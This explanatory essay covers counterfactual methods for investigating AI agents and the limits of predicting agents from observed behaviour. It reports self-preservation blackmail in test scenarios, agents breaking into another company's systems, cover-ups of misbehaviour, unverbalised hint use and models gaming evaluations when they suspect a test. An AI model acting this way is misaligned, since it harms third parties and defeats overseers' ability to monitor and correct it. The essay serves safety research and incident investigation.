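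Madapathi also trained models on pairs of outcomes that two different actions would have produced under the same random disturbances. With 20 variables, this improved the structured model's score from 0.41 to 0.33, where lower is better. It made no difference to the structured model with 10 variables, and it did not help the unstructured models.

The simulated environments follow the same kind of equations as the structured model, which gives that model an advantage. The study also did not test language models. An agent that restarts real servers would often have to work out which variables matter before it could use a structured model, and the structured model did worst in that situation.

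## Reconstructing what an AI system would have done

To learn what an AI system would have done, an investigator may be able to change one thing and run it again, because the system is a program. This does not require the system itself to reason about counterfactuals. What she learns depends on how she treats the randomness in the original run.

### Replaying a run or drawing a fresh one

Suppose the AI operator asked for permission before restarting the server last night. Its input contained signs that someone was monitoring it (W=1). Would it have gone ahead without asking if there had been no such signs? The investigator could use any of three procedures, but they answer slightly different questions:

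| Procedure | What carries over from last night | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with the same random seed | Everything except W and its effects | What would the operator have done last night? |
| Resampling with fresh randomness | The program and its input, except W | How often does the operator go ahead without asking in this situation? |
| Inference from similar agents | Evidence about what kind of agent it is | What would an agent of this kind probably have done? |

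Replay is the closest to Pearl's method. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, describe a simulator built for it at DeepMind. At each step t, the world has a state s, and the agent receives an observation o, updates its memory m and performs an action a:

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, ω)

o_t = g(s_t, ω)

m_t = h(m_{t−1}, o_t, ω)

a_t = k(m_t, ω)

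Here ω is the random seed, the only source of randomness. The investigator keeps ω, changes something at one step and reruns the equations from there, so the new run matches the old one before that step. She can skip abduction because ω is the only background variable and she can read it from the log.

If she draws a new ω instead, she is resampling. Suppose she does this many times and finds that the operator goes ahead without asking in 10% of runs with signs of monitoring and 30% of runs without them. The 30% is the answer to an interventional question, because resampling does not use the fact that the operator asked for permission last night.

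Suppose there are 100 nights with signs of monitoring, and the operator asks on 90 of them and goes ahead on the other 10. Without the signs, it would have gone ahead on 30 of the 100. It may have gone ahead anyway on up to 10 of those 30, so it asked on 20 to 30 of them. The probability that it would have gone ahead last night without the signs is therefore between 20/90 and 30/90, or about 0.22 to 0.33. A replay of last night without the signs would instead give a definite yes or no.

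An investigator deciding whether to keep using the operator will probably care more about the 30%, since it describes what to expect on other nights. The replay is more useful for explaining last night, but it is also more fragile. If the altered input makes the operator write one extra word early on, the program may use all its later random numbers for different choices, and the rest of the replay will then resemble last night little more than a fresh run would.

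### Inferring behaviour from similar agents

Sometimes nobody can rerun the agent, because there is no realistic simulation or a company restricts access to its technology. Déletang and colleagues use a simple game to show what an outsider can still do. The game has two identical rooms, each containing a red reward and a green reward. At the start of each episode, one of two gates opens at random and lets the agent into one room. The episode ends when the agent picks up a reward.

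An unknown agent enters through the open gate and picks up the red reward. Would it still have picked up the red reward if the other gate had been open?

The researchers trained one agent to collect red rewards and another to collect green ones, and recorded how each behaved. They assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be either type. Given that it picked up the red reward, their model gave a probability of 0.996 that it was the red-seeking type and 0.992 that it would also have picked up the red reward in the other room.

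We can recover the second number from the first. A red-seeking agent picks up the red reward with probability 0.996 in this model, and a green-seeking one does so with probability 0.004. Averaging over the two types gives

0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 ≈ 0.992

Only the agent's type carries over to the imagined episode, and whether it slips is sampled again. The probabilities may also fall short of 1 because the researchers started each estimate from a flat prior, which keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1 even when an agent never makes a mistake.

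Déletang and colleagues warn that we cannot make meaningful counterfactual claims without a suitable reference population of agents. The answer of 0.992 depends heavily on that population. Suppose we add a third type, which picks up red in the first room and green in the second, and consider all three types equally likely. If agents make no slips, the observation rules out only the green-seeking type, and the answer drops to 0.5.

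Agents of this third kind exist. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a pill in mazes where the type of floor always indicated which side the pill was on, and it reached the pill more than 98% of the time. When the experimenters placed the pill independently of the floor, the agent succeeded only about half the time, because it was following the floor. An analyst whose reference population contained only pill-seekers would have made a very confident but wrong prediction about its behaviour in the new mazes.

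### Recovering the randomness behind a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible token, and the program then picks one at random, favouring high scores. An investigator often has the text and the model but not the random numbers used to pick the tokens. Ivi Chatzi and colleagues in 2024, and Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues in 2025, published methods for this case.

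Both methods treat each token choice as a Gumbel-max model, which adds random noise to each possible token's score. The investigator first infers what the noise could have been at each position, given the tokens that appeared. She then changes the prompt or the model's weights and generates a new text with the inferred noise. Many sets of noise fit the original text, so the result is a probability distribution over possible texts.

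This procedure always favours the tokens in the original text. If a token appeared, its noise must have been high enough for it to beat every other token, so the investigator discards every set of noise values in which it was too low. In the remaining sets, the token's noise is higher on average than it would otherwise be, and the token keeps this advantage after the change. This is often desirable, since changing a character's name in a prompt, for example, should leave the rest of the story much the same.

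It can go badly wrong when a token changes its meaning. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, give the example of a text game in which the agent meets a bear in the woods and chooses between three numbered options. It picks option 2, which is to hide. What would it have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion? Suppose the model's probabilities are as follows:

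| Option | With the bear | Probability | With the lion | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face it | 0.20 | Cautious act | 0.35 |
| 2 | Hide | 0.50 | Face it | 0.30 |
| 3 | Run away | 0.30 | Cautious act | 0.35 |

Option 2 does worse against each of the other options in the lion scene than in the bear scene, so any noise that makes the agent choose it with the lion would also have made the agent choose it with the bear. The 30% of cases in which the agent faces the lion therefore all lie within the 50% in which it hides from the bear, and the token-level answer is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. Because the agent was cautious with the bear, the method doubles the probability that it is reckless with the lion.

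### Carrying over the meaning of an act

Pona and colleagues propose to infer the noise behind the meaning of an act instead of the noise behind its tokens. Someone first has to choose a variable Y that describes the meaning, such as whether the act is cautious or courageous. The method then has three steps:

1. Infer the noise in Y from the meaning of the observed act.
2. Use that noise to work out how likely each meaning is in the new situation.
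3. Turn the meanings back into acts. Among the acts with a given meaning, each keeps its usual share of the probability.

In the game, the agent is cautious with probability 0.80 when it meets the bear and 0.70 when it meets the lion. If we apply the Gumbel-max model to caution and courage, any noise that makes the agent cautious with the lion also makes it cautious with the bear. So if the agent was cautious with the bear, the probability that it would have been cautious with the lion is 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. Options 1 and 3 each get half of this probability, and the remaining 0.125 is the probability of facing the lion.

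This works only if the noise covers the whole step from situation to meaning. In this game, the option completely determines the meaning, so if the only noise in Y came from labelling an option as cautious or courageous, seeing the label would reveal nothing about that noise, and the answer would be 0.30, the same as for a fresh run.

Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactuals average out to the ordinary interventional probabilities. In the example, an agent that was cautious with the bear would face the lion with probability 0.125, and one that faced the bear would certainly face the lion. Weighting these by 0.80 and 0.20 gives 0.30, the interventional probability. The Gumbel-max model has the same property, but this doesn't show that either method's answers about individual runs are right.

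They also compared the two methods experimentally. In one test, they altered the internal workings of GPT-2 XL so that biographies of men became more like biographies of women, and checked whether the person's most likely profession changed as a side effect. In another, they changed the last token of a prompt taken from a Reddit comment and checked whether the emotion of the continuation changed. The table shows how often the meaning changed, first with categories that people had chosen and then with categories that a language model had found:

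| Test | Chosen categories: abstract method | Chosen categories: token-level | Found categories: abstract method | Found categories: token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-2 XL | 4% | 40% | 12% | 38% |
| Comments, GPT-2 XL | 2% | 32% | 27% | 54% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 37% | 41% | 67% |

The abstract method keeps the meaning stable much more often, but it is designed to do so. A method that copied the original meaning every time would have scored a perfect 0%, so the test doesn't measure whether the meaning should have stayed the same. The models were also small, and GPT-2 XL dates from 2019.

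It is unclear which answer about the lion is correct. If the program chooses tokens by adding Gumbel noise, and would have used the same random numbers in the jungle, then 0.60 is the right answer about that program, even if it looks odd. The 0.125 makes more sense if the agent's caution with the bear came from something lasting, such as a character it was playing. If the caution was luck, there is no reason to carry it over, and the investigator might as well use the 0.30. Pona and colleagues say their approach may be preferable when a language model stands in for something in the real world, such as a person in a simulated society, where the random numbers are only a detail of the software.

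The abstract method is more practical for outsiders because it needs only samples of the model's output, while the token-level method needs the model's internal scores. But the abstract method needs many samples, and someone has to decide which meanings matter.

### Resampling a model's reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An investigator may want to know which sentences in it affected the answer or action. For example, if the operator wrote "This restart is urgent" and then went ahead with the restart without permission, the investigator may want to know whether that sentence influenced the decision.

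Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, answer such questions by resampling. For each sentence S, they let the model continue 100 times from just after S, and 100 times from just before it, so that in the second case it writes some other sentence T in its place. They drop the cases where T means much the same as S, and compare the final answers:

importance(S) = D_KL[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]

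Here A is the final answer with S in place, A′ is the answer without it, and "T ≉ S" means that a separate model judges the two sentences to be dissimilar. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

D_KL[p ‖ q] = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

A sentence that makes no difference has an importance of zero. If the operator goes ahead 80% of the time with the sentence and 50% of the time without it, the importance is about 0.22.

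Bogdan and colleagues call this measure "counterfactual importance", but it answers an interventional question. They keep the text before S and draw fresh randomness for everything after it, so the result describes what usually happens after such a beginning, not what would have happened in the original run. The interventional answer is unusually free of confounding, because a language model's next token depends only on the text so far and fresh randomness. No hidden factor can influence both the sentence and what follows it, as drunkenness did in the casino.

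They applied the measure to 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by a model with 14 billion parameters. Sentences that stated plans or expressed doubts about earlier steps mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older method, in which the model is interrupted after each sentence and made to answer, had rated the calculations as more important. That method underrates early plans because the model has not yet done the calculations they call for.

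In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It started by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Deciding to check the first digit could change the model's final answer, even though the sentence stating that decision contains no arithmetic.

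### Ideas that come back after deletion

The measure can understate a sentence's importance. If the investigator removes "This restart is urgent", the operator still has the prompt and the earlier reasoning that led to it, and may well write something similar later. The final action then stays the same, and the idea looks unimportant even though the operator acted on it.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by resampling again whenever the idea comes back. They call the number of attempts needed to get rid of it the sentence's resilience. They then compute a corrected measure, using only the continuations in which no later sentence resembles the deleted one:

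importance++(S_i) = D_KL[p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

One study applied resampling to a test scenario in which a model can blackmail someone at a fictional company, apparently to protect itself. For each of four reasoning models, it collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and resampled 100 times at each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their corrected importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that made plans had more effect.

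Macar and colleagues conclude that the sentences about survival were mostly rationalisations. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the threat to the model had no influence. The prompt still describes the threat after those sentences are removed, and the model could respond to it without writing about it. The method also partly explains the higher score for plans, since a model that never writes anything resembling a plan for blackmail is unlikely to carry one out.

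Another of their experiments shows that a model can respond to part of its prompt without mentioning it. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and picked 40 chains of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each chain off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. They then placed each piece under the same question without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The model gave the professor's answer more often as the pieces got longer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have biased many small choices in the reasoning. For example, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

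Investigators also have to be careful about what they insert. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other chains of thought had little effect on the final decision. Similar sentences resampled from the model at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail completely. The immediate effects were closer, with handwritten sentences changing the model's plan 65% of the time in the blackmail scenario and resampled ones 67%. The model has no information about where a sentence came from, so the difference in final decisions must lie in the wording and how well it fits the context. An experimenter who tries only handwritten sentences could therefore wrongly conclude that the model's reasoning has little influence on what it does.

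### Investigating incidents

After an incident, the right remedy may depend on what the system would have done in other conditions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a model that has done something destructive. A simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough if the model was merely confused, but a model that acted deliberately will get around it. The investigator therefore needs to know how the model would have behaved had the filter been in place.

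In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. METR describes it as an outline of the questions that external investigators should answer, the access they might need and how to share what they find.

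One question is whether the agents in the Hugging Face incident would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To answer it, METR wants researchers to be able to run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also asks for complete transcripts or the original environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

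Running the models again in similar situations is resampling. If the agents did something worse in 5 out of 100 such runs, the 5% would be a rate for those situations, not the probability that the agents would have done it in July. An exact replay is probably not feasible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that coordinated for several days on a shared message board, so a replay would need the random numbers used by every agent and the state of computers that OpenAI did not control. But the rate is more useful for deciding whether and how to use the models again.

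METR also suggests retraining the model without parts of its training data to see whether the behaviour still appears. This would test whether that data caused the behaviour, which rerunning the finished model cannot do, but retraining a large model is expensive.

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and that METR had already documented 44 in a May 2026 report. Such a log could help supply the reference population that outsiders need when they cannot run a model. But it would also have to include occasions when similar agents behaved well, because a list of failures alone doesn't show how common failures are.

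In practice, outsiders have had much less access than METR proposes. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July (METR, reproduced in beSpacific, 2026). Earlier incidents during training were outside the scope, so the researchers could do little to investigate how the behaviour arose. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms, and quotes METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, as saying that the AI tools his team used to analyse the incident were "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. That is a serious weakness if, as in the blackmail experiments, the reasons a model writes down have little effect on what it does.

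Transcripts may also be incomplete, and even a perfect replay gives the wrong answer if it starts from a false log. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

An organisation that runs its own tests is in a better position because it does not have to ask a developer for the records. The UK government's AI Security Institute had this advantage when it investigated why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against outsiders during the institute's own evaluations (AISI, 2026). The model still belonged to Anthropic, which did a separate analysis.

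In November 2026, OpenAI announced that METR and three other research groups would assess its internal models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI describes METR's assessment as "less expansive" than one METR proposed in October. METR's proposal said that outside researchers should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Mother Jones is not a neutral observer, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But an investigator would need the tools on METR's list to rerun an agent under changed conditions instead of guessing from its transcripts.

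## How far observed behaviour predicts unobserved behaviour

An investigator who cannot rerun an agent has only the record of what it did under other conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much she can infer from that record. The paper assumes that the agent behaves as if it had a structural causal model of its surroundings and chose the act with the highest expected utility in that model. The investigator can see what the agent observed, what it did and how well things turned out, but not its internal model, so she has to allow for every model that fits what she sees.

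An agent is grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of its acts match the real effects. In symbols, P̂_d(v) = P_d(v) for every act d, where P_d(v) is the real probability of the outcomes v after act d, and P̂_d(v) is the probability the agent assigns to them. It is reasonable to assume that an agent trained for a long time in an environment is grounded there, but the assumption covers only the environment in which the agent was observed.

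The preference gap between two acts is the difference between their expected utilities in a new environment, according to the agent's own beliefs:

Δ(d over d*) = Ê[Y | d, new environment] − Ê[Y | d*, new environment]

Here Y is the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. The agent is weakly predictable if the investigator can rule out at least one act because another act has a positive gap over it in every internal model that fits the record. It is strongly predictable if she can rule out every act but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the act she can rule out is the dangerous one.

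### Two internal models and opposite treatments

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Y is 1 if the patient does well, and Z is 1 if the patient has high blood pressure. There are five equally common types of patient:

| Type | Blood pressure Z | Y with treatment 0 | Y with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
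| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. A grounded AI knows these rates, so it prefers treatment 1.

Now suppose that all the patients also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who had high blood pressure already. But nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment with high blood pressure, and the AI may believe anything about them. Here are two internal models, M and N, that both agree with the first table but differ once the second drug fixes Z:

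| Type | M: treatment 0 | M: treatment 1 | N: treatment 0 | N: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Success rate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with model M would choose treatment 1 and an AI with model N would choose treatment 0, even though the two would have behaved identically up to now.

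Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients. Treatment 1 works for both types, while treatment 0 works for type 4 but not type 1. The other 60% might all do well or all do badly under either treatment, so the expected utility of treatment 1 is between 0.4 and 1, and that of treatment 0 is between 0.2 and 0.8. At worst, the gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.4 − 0.8, or −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1, or −0.8. The investigator could rule out one treatment only if the other's worst-case gap were above zero. Both are negative, so she can't rule out either.

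When the change fixes Z at a value z and the AI has no other information about the patient, act d beats act d* in every internal model exactly when

P_d(Z=z, Y=1) > P_d*(Z=z, Y=1) + 1 − P_d*(Z=z)

The left side is the worst case for d and the right side is the best case for d*. The share of observed cases that already had Z=z matters most. Suppose 90% of patients had high blood pressure, and patients with high blood pressure who did well made up 80% of all patients under treatment 1 and 50% under treatment 0. The ranges would then be 0.8 to 0.9 for treatment 1 and 0.5 to 0.6 for treatment 0, so the investigator could rule out treatment 0.

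The theorem is about guarantees, so it treats strange internal models the same as sensible ones. A real system might be quite likely to stick with treatment 1, but this would be a guess about how such systems generalise, which the record of behaviour alone does not support. The problem resembles the one behind the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, except that here the unknown mechanism is inside the agent.

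### More environments and vaguer changes

Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the ranges. Suppose the change fixes both blood pressure and heart rate at high values, and that 40% of patients naturally have the high blood pressure and 50% independently have the high heart rate. Only 20% of the original patients have both, so the AI's beliefs about the other 80% are unknown. If the AI has also been observed in a hospital where everyone's blood pressure was fixed at the high value, half of the patients there already match the new conditions, so its beliefs are unknown for only the other half. Bellot and colleagues prove that observations from an environment like this second hospital always give bounds at least as tight as those from the original environment.

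If the AI learns that something has changed but not how, the investigator can't rule out any act. The preference gap can then be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the AI did before.

Partial knowledge of the change helps a little in predicting the AI's behaviour. Suppose the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have high blood pressure instead of 40%, and nobody knows why. In the original population, patients with high blood pressure always did well on treatment 1 and did well on treatment 0 only half the time, so the AI's choice was easy to predict. But older patients may have high blood pressure for different reasons and respond differently. For those with high blood pressure, Bellot and colleagues' lower limits on the gaps are −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0. They note that these limits are not always tight, so an AI may be more predictable than the limits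 suggest.

Behaviour reveals even less about whether an AI believes its decisions are counterfactually fair, meaning that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. If a decision gives members of one group an average utility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI may believe that belonging to the other group would have changed this by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. The range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so an auditor with only the behavioural record cannot show either that the AI believes its decisions are unfair or that it believes they are close to fair.

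### Correcting the bounds on harm

Bellot and colleagues also derive bounds on how much harm an agent believes its acts cause, but their formula is wrong in both the June 2025 preprint and the version published at the ICML conference that July. They define the harm of an act, compared with a default act, as the expected amount by which the default would have turned out better. If utility is either 0 or 1, the harm is the probability that the default would have gone well and the act would not.

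In the restart example, let Y=1 mean no outage. A grounded operator believes that there is no outage on 72% of nights with a restart and 90% of nights without one. Let q be the probability that a night would have no outage with or without a restart. The harm of a restart is then 0.90 − q. Since q must lie between 0.62 and 0.72, the harm is between 0.18 and 0.28. This is the same range that the company's trial gave for the share of nights on which a restart causes an outage.

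The printed formula gives 0.62 to 0.72, which is the range for q. It would also say that choosing between two treatments that always work causes the maximum possible harm. Subtracting q from the default's success rate gives the correct bounds:

max(0, E[Y_0] − E[Y_1]) ≤ harm ≤ min(E[Y_0], 1 − E[Y_1])

Here Y_0 is the utility under the default and Y_1 is the utility under the act. The broader point still holds after the correction, because behaviour limits what a grounded agent can believe about harm.

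### How much the assumptions matter

Real agents will not be perfectly grounded. Bellot and colleagues let the AI's beliefs in the medical example differ from the real probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. They sampled beliefs at random within this limit and found worst-case gaps of −0.55 and −0.88, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 under perfect grounding. Sampling can miss the extreme cases, and a direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9 if the beliefs about each treatment can be off by 0.1.

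An agent may also fail to choose the best act when another is nearly as good. The investigator can allow for this by requiring the worst-case gap to exceed a margin λ instead of zero.

For safety, the most doubtful assumption seems to be that she can observe the agent's utility. Training may have given the medical AI a goal that only correlated with patients' health in the cases it saw. If the AI's own goal is met with probability at least 0.9 whenever a patient does well, the limits on the gaps become −0.64 and −0.82. If we assume nothing about how the AI's goal relates to patients' health, both limits are −1 and the record is useless for prediction.

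Richens and colleagues gave some support to the assumption that a capable agent has a world model by showing that agents able to reach many multi-step goals must have learned to predict their environment. But a system that plans in some situations and follows habits in others may not act on any single model, and then even the wide bounds can fail. The theorems also assume unlimited data, no feedback loops, and an agent that has tried every act at least occasionally.

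Other assumptions make prediction easier. If the investigator knew that the AI believed no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery, she could treat the patients with high blood pressure as representative. The AI would then expect treatment 1 to work every time and treatment 0 half the time, so she could predict that it would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues use a weaker assumption of this kind, which narrows the bounds in their example but not enough to predict the AI's choice.

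### If the model had not taken it for a test

Evaluators of AI models often want to know what a model would have done if it had not taken the situation for a test. The AI operator's record of good behaviour comes entirely from nights with signs of monitoring in its input (W=1), so the formula does not constrain its preferences on nights without them. The worst-case gap is −1 for every act, and more nights of good behaviour under monitoring would not change that.

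The evaluators could compare runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't. But a scenario that looks artificial may affect both what the model says and what it does, and a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 (a safety report published with the model), Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always verbalise.

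Evaluators can instead intervene on the model's belief that it is being tested. Let B=1 if the model represents the situation as a test. The evaluators leave the scenario unchanged, set B to 0 and see what the model does. They usually attempt this with activation steering. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The evaluators find a direction in these numbers that separates tests from other situations, then suppress it while the model works. If each run uses fresh randomness, this is a form of resampling, so the result is a rate of misbehaviour.

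Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, reports "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", especially cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarises the card for the later Mythos Preview, describes a similar increase in cooperation with misuse but limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it.

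*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of steering an open model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, to be less or more aware of being tested. Suppressing this awareness left the model's self-preservation score nearly unchanged. Increasing it lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%, while the share of responses with words suggesting awareness rose from 0.8% to 5.2%.

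One reading is that the model rarely suspected a test, so there was little suspicion to suppress, but that it would have behaved better if it had suspected one. This would be reassuring about the original score, because test awareness would not have made the model look safer than it was. But the 0.8% counts only suspicions the model wrote down, and the drop to 39.9% could also have come from some other effect of the steering.

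*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that awareness of being tested can make models either more or less willing to comply with harmful requests. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model would have behaved worse if it had been unaware of the test.

### What else the steering changes

Ideally, the intervention would set B to 0 and change only what B influences. In practice, the direction that separates tests from other situations may also separate suspicious requests from ordinary ones, since many safety tests contain suspicious requests. Suppressing that direction could then make the model less wary in general. This might explain why the steered Claude models cooperated more with misuse, even if their belief about being tested played no part.

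Steering can also change too little, since it might stop a model from mentioning a test without removing its belief that it is being tested. According to an online summary of *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, one of Anthropic's steering vectors eliminated the model's mentions of being tested without changing the rate of misaligned behaviour, while another raised that rate to 8%. The evaluation itself does not show which result is closer to the model's behaviour in real use.

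A team at the UK's AI Security Institute examined this kind of experiment and found that the effects were not monotonic, gentic.news reports, so stronger steering does not necessarily bring the model closer to the desired belief. The team thought that Anthropic's experiments probably do reveal models gaming their evaluations, but urged caution about safety claims based on steering. They also recommended studying how steering in unrelated directions affects models. If an unrelated direction increases misbehaviour by as much, the increase is poor evidence about the belief. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that models can learn to detect steering, which could give a model a new reason to think that someone is experimenting on it.

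The evaluators also have to decide what the model should believe instead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model trained to produce a marker when it believes it is being tested. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can test a model that is already in use. Instructions in the prompt also worked better than steering vectors in this study, but a model that is good at spotting tests might not believe the instructions.

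Even a perfect intervention on B would leave the artificial scenario in place, and real users might rarely produce anything like it. To learn how the model behaves in real use, the evaluators would also have to change the scenario, including whatever made the model suspicious. This is closer to the backtracking reading of the question and may call for more realistic tests instead of steering.

The best way to check steering is to test it on a model whose behaviour in deployment the experimenters already know. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write type hints, which are notes in Python code about the kinds of values it handles, more often during evaluations than in deployment. When they steered it during evaluations with a vector taken from the model before this training, it behaved as it did in deployment.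 This shows that the method can recover a hidden difference in behaviour. But type hints are harmless, so removing a model's general wariness would probably not affect them. A vector that passed this test could still distort the results of a test with harmful requests by removing that wariness.

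## Harm and responsibility as comparisons with what would have happened

After an incident, people usually want to know whether the system harmed anyone and who or what was responsible. Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted philosophical view of harm, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. An outage after the AI operator restarts a server therefore doesn't prove that the operator harmed the company's customers, because the server might have failed anyway.

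### Measuring harm against a default act

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses this account to quantify harm. Its first example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while some of the patients who die from treatment 2 would have survived untreated.

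The measure compares what happened with what would have happened under a default act x₀, which here is giving no treatment. If the agent did x, the outcome was y and V is the affected person's utility, the harm is

h(x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_x₀=y* | X=x, Y=y) · max(0, V(y*) − V(y))

To measure harm, we keep the background variables as they were, work out how well the person would have done under the default, and count how much worse they actually did. If they would have done worse under the default, the harm is zero and the difference counts as a benefit. To find an act's expected harm before performing it, an agent averages the harm over the possible outcomes.

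Let utility be 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not. Treatment 1 then has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3. If the allergy is independent of whether a patient would survive untreated, treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them.

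In the restart example, the default is to leave the server alone, and utility is 1 without an outage and 0 with one. On a night with a restart and an outage, the harm is the probability of necessity, which is 0.64 in the engineer's model. The probability of an outage on a night with a restart is 0.28, so the average harm over all such nights is 0.28 × 0.64, or about 0.18.

That is also the average effect of a restart, but only because restarts never prevent outages under the engineer's equation. If they sometimes do, the prevented outages offset some of the harm in the average. This is why the company's trial results are consistent with any expected harm from 0.18 to 0.28.

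Richens and colleagues make an agent more careful by subtracting λ times the expected harm from its expected utility, where λ is a positive number. Penalising harm in this way differs from making the agent avoid risk. In one of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects $100 back, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to whatever she would have received.

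An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the clever trade, however large the penalty, because it counts the market's fluctuations against its own action. An assistant that penalises harm relative to leaving the investment alone chooses the trade if the harm penalty λ is above about 12. At lower values, it multiplies the investment by 20, at an expected harm of about $158, so a modest aversion to harm does not guarantee caution.

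### Why outcome statistics are not enough

Most training objectives score an agent only on what it did and what happened. Richens and colleagues call these factual objectives and prove that they cannot reliably prevent needless harm. They call an act strictly harmful if another act has at least as high expected utility and lower expected harm. They show that for any factual objective, the environment can change so that some policy that maximises the objective performs a strictly harmful act, even if the agent retrains after the change.

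The theorem requires at least two acts besides the default. It also requires the person to care enough about outcomes that, for any two of these acts, the best outcome of one is better than the worst outcome of the other. The proof constructs two environments with the same outcome statistics but different harms.

Suppose a security update forces the operator either to restart the server or to move its traffic to a backup machine, and each act leads to an outage on 28% of nights. In one environment, restarting causes outages on 28% of nights and prevents them on 10%, while moving the traffic causes them on 18% and prevents none. In a second environment, these figures are swapped. A factual objective gives each act the same score in both environments. If it scores restarting higher, an agent that maximises it chooses the more harmful act in the first environment. If it scores moving the traffic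 higher, the agent does so in the second. If it scores them equally, it permits the more harmful act in both. Retraining doesn't help because the two environments also produce the same data.

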